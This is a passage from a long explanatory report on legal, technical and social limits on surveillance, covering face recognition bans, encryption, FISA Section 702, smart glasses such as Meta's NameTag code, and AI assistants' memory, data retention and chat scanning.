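The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law permitting it, and officers need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

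These conditions resemble the procedure in the Wiretap Act, but they apply only to "real-time" identification. Police who search recorded footage face lighter rules, although footage from a few hours ago may reveal as much as a live feed. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics said this violated the EU's AI Act, and part of the dispute was whether identifying someone shortly after the event counts as real-time.

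In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include face recognition on recorded footage, until as late as December 2027. It did not propose weakening the prohibitions. In later negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states both supported adding a prohibition on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The text of the face recognition bans is so far intact, but the bans are less than two years old.

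### Designs that remove the capability

A design can remove a capability that laws and bans only forbid people to use. In December 2023, after several years of geofence warrants, Google announced that it would move Location History from its own servers to users' devices. According to the Supreme Court, it made the change in July 2025. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police can still get a warrant to search a phone, but they have to know whose phone to search.

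Google's change protects users whether or not judges think people expect privacy, and it took effect almost a year before the ruling in *Chatrie*. Users lost some convenience because they could no longer view their timeline on the web, and police lost a method that had occasionally identified an unknown suspect. However, Google made the decision alone and could reverse it with a software update. The change also didn't affect the location data that other companies hold.

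With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company that carries the message can't hand over a readable copy. WhatsApp extended this to all its users in 2016. The drawback is that police with a valid warrant can't get readable messages from the company either, even in a kidnapping.

Governments have repeatedly pushed back against strong encryption. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple refused to build the access, but it withdrew its strongest backup encryption from users in Britain while keeping it available elsewhere. American officials announced in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand, but within weeks newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

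Encryption gained unexpected support after hackers broke into networks designed to allow wiretaps. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

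In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo to Apple's online storage, the iPhone would compute a short code from it and compare that code with a list made from those images. Apple's reviewers would see the matching photos only after about 30 matches. Apple said the plan was more private than scanning everyone's pictures on its servers, because the company would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

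More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They worried mainly that a government could demand that Apple add political images to the list, since phones would search for whatever was on it. Apple could promise to refuse, but the software would not prevent such additions. The company paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, an Apple executive gave much the same reason as the critics, saying that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

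This is a rare case in which people stopped function creep before anyone had installed the system. But Apple's refusal to scan had a serious downside. Apple reported 267 instances of suspected abuse material in 2023, while Google reported more than a million. In December 2024, people whose abuse appears in such images sued Apple for failing to detect them. The gap in reports doesn't show how much abuse scanning would have prevented, but the refusal very likely harmed someone.

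### Expiry dates

An expiry date reduces the advantage of an established system, because its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The most prominent American example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a separate court order for each target.

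Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2012, 2018 and 2024. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) reports that earlier renewals lasted more than five years. The 2024 renewal lasted only about two. During the 2024 debate, a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12, 2026.

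The surveillance continued anyway because existing court authorizations stay in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The intelligence court had approved the latest ones in March, so agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. Companies also have to keep cooperating. When Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center.

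The lapse reflected more than lawmakers' judgment of the program, since Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as temporary head of the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first and hoped for a warrant requirement.

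The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That reliance makes it difficult for Congress to let the power expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency once used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, expired in March 2020, and Congress never restored it. By then the agency had shut down what remained of the phone records program. An expiry date seems to end a power more easily when the people using it no longer need it much.

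A law that expires can also be replaced by a broader one. In July 2014, Britain's Parliament took four days to pass an emergency law on retaining communications data, set to expire on December 31, 2016. The law expired on schedule, but by then Parliament had replaced it with a permanent law that allowed more.

An end date works against the people observed when legislators attach it to a limit on monitoring instead of a monitoring power. California banned face recognition in police body cameras in 2019, but state senators had added a provision that ended the ban on January 1, 2023. Carrier Management (2022) reported that news coverage of rising retail theft made it harder for the ACLU to get the ban extended. The ban expired without legislators having to repeal it, and California now has no statewide rule specific to body cameras, according to Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades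 to address the spread of facial recognition*.

### Germany's surveillance count

Most reviews consider one surveillance power at a time and so miss how small steps add up. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has warned that the state must not come close to total surveillance of society, even through powers that might each be acceptable on their own. Scholars developed the idea of a "total surveillance account" from its rulings, and the German government commissioned the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to attempt one.

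The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) describes an assessment of more than 3,200 legal powers. The researchers scored each power on criteria such as how secret it was and whether it affected people other than the target, then considered the safeguards on its use. Most powers fell in the middle range of severity.

The researchers could not establish how often officials used these surveillance powers. According to heise online's *Monitoring*, the intelligence services gave no figures, citing secrecy, and most police computer systems did not routinely record which legal power an officer had relied on. Saarland has required officers to state the legal power since 2021. The largest item the researchers found was passenger data, of which airlines sent more than 424 million pieces to the federal police in 2022.

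A count like this could give people a fixed baseline, which they lack when they compare each new power only with the one before. But it did not oblige anyone to refuse a new power, and the next government's coalition agreement included no plan to continue it. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law carried on with the project and put an interactive version online in May 2026 (*A Tool for Democratic Transparency*, 2026). The count's main practical use so far may be to show which records police would have to keep before anyone could measure surveillance.

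### Which differences the cases can explain

The anchors differ in who can enforce them, who can undo them, and what people can do instead.

| Anchor | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Prosecutors, judges and people recorded | Congress | Silent video |
| Polygraph Act | Labor officials and workers | Congress | Written honesty tests |
| Illinois biometric law | People whose data a company took | State legislators | Services based abroad |
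| New Orleans limits | Mainly the police department | City council | A private camera network |
| On-device Location History | Nobody needs to | Google | Other companies' location data |
| Section 702's end date | Takes effect automatically | Congress | Court orders that outlast the law |

Enforcement best explains which limits held. The wiretapping laws of 1934 and 1968 both named the act of interception, but people who had been tapped could use the second much more effectively. Illinois and Texas passed similar biometric laws a year apart, but Illinois let private citizens enforce its law, which affected companies years before the Texas law did. In New Orleans, the police largely decided for themselves whether they had broken the rule. Each case also involved other differences. For example, the 1968 Act gave police a lawful way to tap phones.

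Whether a law names an act or a technology does not reliably predict whether it will hold. The 1934 law named an act and failed. San Francisco named a technology, and its ban has lasted more than seven years, though with violations. Illinois did some of both, listing particular kinds of body measurement and regulating how companies collect them. The lie detector law suggests that a definition by purpose needs fewer revisions when devices change, but that does not help if nobody enforces the law.

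It is also unclear from these cases whether a limit held because it was strong or because it faced little pressure. Employers gave up a polygraph test that barely worked, while New Orleans reversed its ban during a wave of killings. San Francisco might have done the same if its homicides had risen as sharply, and the polygraph law might have failed if the machines had been accurate. Google's change has lasted less than a year and a half, compared with 58 years for the Wiretap Act.

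The choice of cases probably makes anchors look stronger than they are. People remember the Wiretap Act because it is still in force, but few remember a local rule that a council quietly dropped or a privacy feature that a company removed. Secret violations also make anchors look stronger. In New Orleans, officers received live alerts for about two years before the public found out. A fairer test would follow every anchor adopted in a given period. The roughly 23 city bans passed by the end of 2021 would be a good first group, if researchers checked how often police ran or requested searches as well as whether each ban was still law.

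## AI devices that observe bystanders

San Francisco's ban on face recognition applies to the police and other city departments, but not to a tourist wearing sunglasses with a built-in camera. Few of the limits that have held against governments and employers cover private people who watch one another. For a few years, social disapproval seemed to be enough to restrain this kind of watching.

In 2013 Google began selling Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles, with a camera beside the right eye, to selected buyers for $1,500. Novak (2026) recalls in *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?* that some bars banned it that year, before its official release, because people feared that wearers would record them without consent. Novak found no clear case of anyone punching a wearer in the face, and only two well-known incidents that came close, so the violence that many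 now associate with Glass is mostly legend. Google discontinued the consumer version in 2015, but Glass was still used in logistics and health care, according to Tech Monitor.

Camera glasses later became popular in a form that looks like ordinary Ray-Bans and costs around $250. Meta sells them with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, which reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026). Meta has about 76% of the world market, according to *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (CIVICUS Lens, 2026).

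Like the doorbell sales, the sales figures for glasses don't establish that a norm against wearing cameras held in 2015 and has since eroded. Glass was expensive, looked odd and did little that a phone could not, so it might have failed even if nobody had minded the camera. Strangers could also see that someone was wearing Glass. They may object less to the newer glasses because they don't notice them, rather than because they have got used to them.

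### From pictures to names

The newer glasses differ from Glass mostly in what software can do with the pictures. In 2024 two Harvard students wore Meta's glasses in public and ran strangers' faces through PimEyes, a face search site. They then used public databases to find the strangers' workplaces, relatives and home addresses. Collins writes that in several cases the students approached people and confirmed the details in conversation, without telling them how they had been identified. The students needed only a consumer product and services that anyone could use, so they could do this without Meta's cooperation. A company that leaves face recognition out of its glasses therefore removes the easiest way to identify strangers with them, but wearers can still use other services to do it.

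Other features transcribe speech, store the text and make it searchable. A woman in a café might overhear someone at the next table describe a medical test and forget it by evening. If her glasses transcribed the room, she could look up what the stranger had said six months later. Until now, forgetting has protected the stranger, much as the cost of surveillance once protected drivers. *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, raises part of this problem. It warns that some glasses have microphones that can record background conversations in which the wearer takes no part.

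### NameTag

In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported, citing internal documents, that Meta was developing a face recognition feature for its glasses called NameTag. One memo reportedly described launching it during a "dynamic political environment," when Meta expected its critics to be busy with other things. In April more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap the feature, according to EPIC (2026), one of the groups. Meta said it was still "thinking through" face recognition and would not release it without first taking "a very thoughtful approach."

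Much of the system was already on people's phones. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published on June 4, reported that by January Meta had begun adding core components of the system to Meta AI, the app that wearers need for key features of the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. The feature was dormant. Two outside security researchers examined the app and reproduced key parts of the analysis.

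The code included three AI models: one to detect faces in the camera's images, one to crop them and one to convert each face into a faceprint. The app would then compare each faceprint with those in a database on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. The database was set up to receive updates from Meta. The app would also save unrecognized faces in a folder marked "pending." A stranger's phone could therefore have stored the faceprint of a passerby who had never used a Meta product.

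Meta declined to answer ten questions before publication, including whether it had already created the database of faces and whether data about unrecognized people would ever reach its servers. Afterward, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading." Andy Stone, a vice president, wrote that the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist." WIRED found that, the day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition software, the "Person recognized" alert or the folder for unknown faces. Stone then described the feature as purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

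Meta never enabled NameTag for users, but it has not promised to abandon it. It did not immediately answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code and whether it still meant to pursue the feature. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta also kept an active license for another company's face recognition software, which supports up to 10 million facial templates. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public outcry for the code's removal. That seems right given the timing, but the removal is less secure than the votes against Flock's cameras because Meta alone decides whether the code returns.

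If the memo is accurate, Meta expected people to object and hoped to launch while they were distracted. That would have been an attempt to loosen a norm by installing the technology before persuading the people it would identify. The attempt failed partly because Meta had put the software in a phone app, which researchers can take apart. If the glasses had sent faces to Meta's servers for matching, outsiders would have had much less to examine.

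### The recording light

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a small white light on the frame of its glasses that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. European regulators have doubted from the start that this is enough. After Ireland's regulator questioned the light's size, Meta and EssilorLuxottica made it larger and added a blinking pattern, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*.

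Regulators still had concerns about the larger light. In September 2026 the privacy regulator in Hamburg, Germany, published a 53-page report after taking apart a pair of the glasses. According to PPC Land's summary, the report found that people near a wearer usually can't tell that the glasses are recording them, because the light is often too dim to notice. The EDPB added that people could mistake a white light for a reflection or the glare of the sun.

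Some wearers have also removed the light. In October 2025 a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable it, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). The glasses already stopped recording if someone covered the light with tape, but changing the hardware got around that check. By July 2026 Meta was updating the glasses to turn off the camera if someone had tampered with the light.

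A harder problem is that the AI can analyze the wearer's surroundings through the camera without turning the light on, as Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*. The people in view are unlikely to be reassured if an engineer says the glasses are not recording because they save no photo. They want to know whether a camera is examining them, and software can learn a good deal from an image that it deletes a second later. eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* describes similar concerns about prototypes that frequently capture images and sound without the usual signal.

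This is a plausible case of erosion. The glasses must still show a light when someone is recording, but more of what they do now falls outside that rule. Strangers can therefore go without a warning without anyone having to argue that they should.

Better signals would help somewhat. The EDPB wants lights visible in many conditions, sounds such as a shutter click, and frames that are easier to distinguish from ordinary glasses. A small 2025 study cited by eWeek found that people rated purely visual signals as not very useful for bystanders who are distracted or have poor sight, and generally preferred designs that combine several kinds of signal. But even a perfect signal only informs people, which leaves the question, raised in KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, of what someone does once they know that a wearer is recording.

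### Wearable recorders and AI note-takers

Some devices capture only audio. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, whose $50 wristband listens through the day and turns conversations into summaries and reminders. Meta bought Limitless, which had sold a recording pendant. Another pendant, Friend, listens constantly and sends its wearer messages as a companion would. When its maker covered parts of the New York subway with advertisements in the fall of 2025, passengers defaced many of them, often with complaints about surveillance.

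AI note-takers do much the same in online meetings. One participant connects the software to a calendar or video account, and it transcribes and summarizes the conversation. It often appears in the participant list, though some products run unseen on one person's computer.

People who did not choose these tools have begun to sue. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, Justin Brewer alleged that Otter's note-taker had recorded him in a Zoom meeting without his consent, though he had no account with the company. According to the complaint, Otter asks the meeting's host for permission but by default does not ask the other participants, and it uses conversations to train its speech recognition. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed that December, an Illinois woman alleged under the state's biometric law that a note-taker had made a voiceprint of her in a meeting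 someone else had set up. The companies' strongest defense is that the person who invited the software agreed to it.

That answer works better under federal law, which requires only one participant's consent, than in states such as California, where every participant must consent. In those states, much depends on whether the note-taker counts as the host's tool, like a tape recorder, or as a separate listener. Plaintiffs argue that the AI company is a separate listener because, unlike a tape recorder's manufacturer, it keeps recordings to improve its models.

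In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a case about software that listens to customer service calls, a federal judge in California let the suit proceed because Google was allegedly *capable* of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have instead asked whether a company actually used the data. The capability test would protect bystanders better, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company did with a recording. It would also give companies a reason to build products that prevent them from reusing the data.

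Meeting participants may at least notice the AI note-taker's name on the screen, but refusing can still be awkward. A junior employee who objects has to ask a manager, in front of everyone, to turn it off, and a job applicant may not dare to ask at all.

### People who never chose the device

People who wear camera glasses get directions, translations and pictures from them, and can read the terms, change the settings or take the glasses off. A bystander, such as a passenger sitting opposite on a train, gets no benefit and has no control over the settings. If he doesn't notice the camera, he won't know to move to another seat. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, told CIVICUS Lens that when a phone is visible, people can walk away, behave differently or ask the person filming to stop.

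Privacy law usually relies on notice and consent, and both work badly for bystanders. The EDPB acknowledged in October that privacy notices don't seem a suitable way to inform people who aren't users, since a manufacturer has no relationship with bystanders and no way to contact them. This would also make it hard for the manufacturer to get valid consent, which can't be obtained after the recording.

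European law also treats the wearer and the company differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts purely personal activity, such as sending a video to a friend. Under the EDPB's narrow interpretation, the exemption does not cover someone who posts the same video on a public account. Companies that provide the AI are not exempt and, according to the EDPB, cannot transfer their obligations to users. The Hamburg regulator concluded that wearers, too, are responsible for getting permission. These rulings establish who has a duty to bystanders, but they don't explain how anyone could fulfill it in a crowded station.

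An opt-out list would require smart glasses to recognize strangers in order to respect their wish not to be recognized. People would have to give a company their faceprints to stop it from using them. An app called Zuckoff instead warns its users when Meta's glasses are nearby, according to Slashdot's *'Zuckoff' App Detects Meta Smartglasses* (2026). It makes each bystander responsible for carrying a phone, installing the app and deciding what to do about every warning.

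Google will begin selling its own AI glasses on December 10, 2026. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) described their privacy protections a month earlier. The glasses are supposed to blur other people's faces whenever the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI, about a scene, so there is no need for a list of whose faces to blur. They also have a recording light, and the camera stops working if something covers that light. According to *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* (Stinson, 2026), Google also says it won't save images from these requests in the wearer's Gemini history, train its AI on them or use them to target advertisements.

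Blurring protects bystanders better than a light because it works without their noticing or doing anything. But the promise about faces covers only questions to the AI. Wearers can still take ordinary photos and videos and upload them to a face search site, as the Harvard students' method shows. A blurred person may also be identifiable from a voice, a uniform or the front door behind them. The blurring is also one company's design choice, which a software update could undo.

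The people most at risk from devices that record bystanders are often the least able to protect themselves. In August 2026, witnesses at a Boston spray pool accused a man of filming children with camera sunglasses, which police seized. He has pleaded not guilty to charges relating to photographing children. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, known for showing that commercial face analysis made more errors on darker-skinned women, discussed the incident in a *Nature* article that October. According to SmarterArticles, she wrote that it shows how such devices can expose bystanders to "intrusive surveillance without their knowledge or consent." Other adults noticed the man and stepped in, so informal enforcement has not vanished, but it depended on people recognizing that the sunglasses contained a camera.

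### The case for the glasses

For some wearers, the same camera is close to a necessity. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, England, says most of his customers for Meta's glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer who can barely read now has the glasses read labels and letters aloud, according to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026). Brassington wrote to the *Guardian* in August 2026, after a week in which British newspapers called the devices "pervert glasses." His patients now worried that strangers would think badly of them.

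The backlash can therefore harm people it isn't aimed at. A ban in a train station would hurt a blind passenger more than a man who wants to film women, since the man could use another hidden camera. Blurring faces would also withhold information that a blind wearer might reasonably want from an AI and that sighted people can already see, such as who has entered a room and whether a friend is smiling. Meta would not tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind or low-vision users. A narrower version could recognize only people who had agreed to it, such as family and coworkers, and immediately discard every other face. It would still have to scan strangers briefly, but it would not need a "pending" folder.

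Reading a medicine label does not require identifying anyone, which weakens the case for putting all the features in one product. The glasses could read text and warn about obstacles without saving images of passersby. Designers have to choose between these uses, and so far the people who would benefit from the camera and those it would capture have had little say.

Ambrose (2026), writing for a Washington think tank that favors technology, argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* against rules aimed at the glasses themselves. Ambrose would instead punish misuse under existing laws and have Congress pass a general privacy law. That would spare the blind passenger, and San Francisco's trouble with its employees' iPhones shows how clumsy a ban on a technology can be. But laws against misuse usually depend on a victim who knows about it, and a woman who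 never learns that a stranger filmed her will not report him. A general privacy law could help if it imposed duties on manufacturers, but Congress has failed for many years to pass one.

### Resistance in 2026

Resistance to camera glasses grew as they became common. Kimery (2026), in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, reported that bans and investigations had widened by October. Wetherspoons, a British pub chain, became the best-known venue to restrict the glasses, although TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons — patchwork bans won't fix the Meta glasses' privacy crisis* doubts that such bans can solve the problem. An initiative in Hamburg would keep the glasses out of swimming pools and public transport. In July, Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported that online criticism was affecting whether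 some owners wore their glasses at all.

Lawyers and officials then took up the privacy of bystanders. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Dupré, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in a class action against Meta added bystanders as a separate group on September 1. Earlier complaints had centered on wearers, including reports that contractors in Kenya were watching their private videos. Prosecutors in Paris opened investigations into the filming of women on the street. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

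There is much more monitoring than in 2013, and people who know about the glasses probably expect more of it, but there is little sign that they have come to approve. *Smart glasses*, from France's privacy regulator, CNIL, reports a survey by the regulator that found concern among respondents, although without an earlier survey it can't show a trend. More people now break the norm against such monitoring, but that doesn't necessarily mean the norm has loosened, and the anger of 2026 suggests that most people still hold it.

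The ban on identifying strangers has also held, at least in these companies' products. Google refused to approve face recognition apps for Glass in 2013, and its new glasses restrict real-time face recognition, according to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026). Meta built a face recognition feature but withdrew it before any wearer could use it.

The baseline for comparison may be eroding instead. In 2013, people objected to the camera itself. Stinson, reviewing Google's announcement, treats a camera with a light and face blurring as a possible fix for a privacy problem. That makes sense compared with Meta's glasses, but much less compared with a street where nobody wears a camera. One reviewer is thin evidence, but this is the kind of shift that *Privacy Nicks* predicts. Chanel Contos, who runs the Australian group Teach Us Consent, fears that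 the glasses will "normalise filming and sharing people without their consent" (University of Sydney, 2026), though this is still a forecast.

Lawmakers could still loosen the rules while the public objects. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing gaps in protection for bystanders. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments are also backing changes to the GDPR that could make it easier for companies to train AI on footage from the glasses. The changes would expressly allow companies to rely on their "legitimate interest" in training AI, which the EDPB thinks is particularly hard to justify when bystanders don't know about the footage. They would also drop an unconditional right to object, though people could use that right only if they knew the footage existed.

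## AI assistants that observe their own users

Like people who wear camera glasses, people who use AI assistants can read the terms and change the settings, but they are also the ones being observed. An assistant with more information about its users can usually do more for them, so companies have reason to collect more for users' benefit as well as for profit. How much users share in practice depends heavily on the default settings, which companies choose and can change with a software update or new terms of service.

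### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. The feature takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI on the laptop to make the screenshots searchable, so someone who remembers seeing a green sofa online can find the page again. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is already backing down on its most controversial AI feature*.

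Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, warned that two lines of code could steal everything a person had typed or viewed on the computer. Britain's data protection regulator made inquiries, according to GB News' *Microsoft will revive 'privacy nightmare' AI screenshot tool Recall*. In June, before the laptops went on sale, Microsoft turned the feature off by default. It then called off the general release. Microsoft promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* to give the feature to volunteer testers first and to add encryption.

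More delays followed. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that Recall had saved pictures of credit card and social security numbers. Microsoft released Recall with the April 2025 Windows update, nearly a year late, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft finally launches the controversial Recall feature after a long delay* (2025). Users now have to opt in. HotHardware's *Microsoft Relaunches Recall And AI Windows Search For Copilot Plus PCs* reports that the pictures stay encrypted on the laptop, where Microsoft says it can't see them, and that owners can remove the feature entirely.

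The revised Recall involved less monitoring than Microsoft first planned, but more than an ordinary laptop did in 2023. Microsoft's retreat also resembles the questionnaire experiment in which people disclosed more when the most intrusive questions came first, since an optional Recall seems mild beside one that looked compulsory. There is no sign that Microsoft planned this, and making Recall off by default helped anyone who would never have found the setting to turn it off.

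The opt-in requirement protects the laptop's owner but not the people who write to them. If a friend sends a message set to disappear after an hour, Recall may save a screenshot of it before then. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal began marking its Windows app with the copy-protection flag that streaming services use to block screenshots, so that Recall captures only a blank space. Signal warned that the flag could interfere with screen readers for blind users, who can turn this protection off.

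### Memory

Early chatbots kept no information from one conversation to the next. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT. The chatbot wrote short notes about users, for example that they had a toddler or a nut allergy, and the system added these notes to later conversations. Users could read the notes, delete any of them or turn the feature off, but it was on by default.

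In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the notes. Users could still turn this off, but they could not inspect what it had gathered from those chats item by item, as they could with the notes. When free users got a version of the feature that June, it switched on automatically for most who already used memory. Users in the European Union and a few neighboring countries had to turn it on themselves, probably because European privacy law is stricter.

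Google made a similar change in August 2025, when Gemini began drawing on past chats by default. It was more cautious in January 2026, when it offered to connect Gemini to a user's email, photos and search history but left this off unless the user chose it.

Most users probably welcome not having to repeat themselves, which gives them a reason to accept an assistant's memory. Information about other people is a harder case. A woman who asks for advice about her brother's drinking may be glad that the assistant remembers it a year later, but her brother has no account where he could delete what it remembers about him.

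### Agents that read the screen

To use a computer for someone, an AI agent has to see what is on the screen. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, released a test version of this feature to developers in October 2024. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which decides where to click. After each click, the software takes another screenshot. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI could keep Operator's screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT conversations.

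These agents can see a great deal even if they retain nothing. An agent looking for a flight confirmation may also capture a doctor's message or a colleague's complaint about the boss in its screenshots. OpenAI let users take over from Operator for passwords and other sensitive steps, and said that the agent collected no screenshots while they did.

In October 2025 OpenAI released a browser, Atlas, with ChatGPT built in. Users can let ChatGPT keep "browser memories" of sites they visit, and can block its access to particular pages. That month *The Washington Post* reported that a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had found that the browser stored memories of research into reproductive health services, including a doctor's name. OpenAI had designed it not to store such details.

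Recall keeps its screenshots on the laptop, while many agents send what they see to a company's servers, yet the agents seem to have provoked much less anger. One explanation is that limits eroded, and after Recall and two years of chatbots, people were no longer shocked by software that looks at the screen. Another is that people start an agent for a task and many agents stop looking when it is over, while Recall was meant to run all day without being asked. Both could be true. It would help to survey people who had used neither and people who had used agents for a year, describing continuous and task-by-task observation to both groups.

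### How long companies keep chats

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic once trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. In 2024 Anthropic also limited data retention to 30 days by default. It changed both practices in August 2025.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would keep new or resumed chats for five years, up from 30 days, if users allowed training. The 30-day limit would still apply to users who refused. To keep using Claude, existing users had to decide by October 8, a deadline Anthropic had moved from September 28. Deleting a conversation would keep it out of future training.

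ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) reports that users were asked about training in a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to on. Anyone who clicked the button without reading agreed to both training and longer storage. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and Wheeler described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Refusing carried no penalty and took one extra click, and Anthropic openly said it wanted better models and better detection of scams and abuse. But the new default counted inattention as agreement instead of refusal. Comparing how many people allowed training under each default would show how much of the agreement was deliberate.

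The change also brought Anthropic closer to its competitors. OpenAI had trained on consumers' chats by default from the start, but in April 2023 it began letting users turn this off. Meta went further than either company in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements. In most countries, people could avoid this only by not talking to the AI.

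Businesses have kept better terms than individual users, who have the least bargaining power. Anthropic's new policy, which collected more data by default, did not apply to its commercial customers, who negotiate contracts and can switch providers.

Users may also lose control of stored chats because of a court order rather than a company decision. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve as evidence ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. Users could not refuse, and most probably never heard about the order. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered the company to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. *Chatrie* limits how police obtain location records from a company, but it does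 not stop private litigants from demanding chats.

### Scanning chats for danger

Companies also examine chats for signs that a user may hurt someone. Unlike with training on chats, letting users opt out would defeat the purpose, because the people a company most wants to find would be the first to do so.

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its systems sent the conversations of users who seemed to be planning harm to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement." The company said it was not then referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. The disclosure came in the middle of a long post about mental health, and Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were incensed.

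Three weeks later, OpenAI announced an exception to its limit on self-harm referrals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was considering suicide, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. He described this as a choice to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. Many parents would accept that reason, but the change gave a second use to a system that OpenAI had just described as reporting only threats to others.

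### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and human reviewers had examined it. The reviewers found that it broke the rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban.

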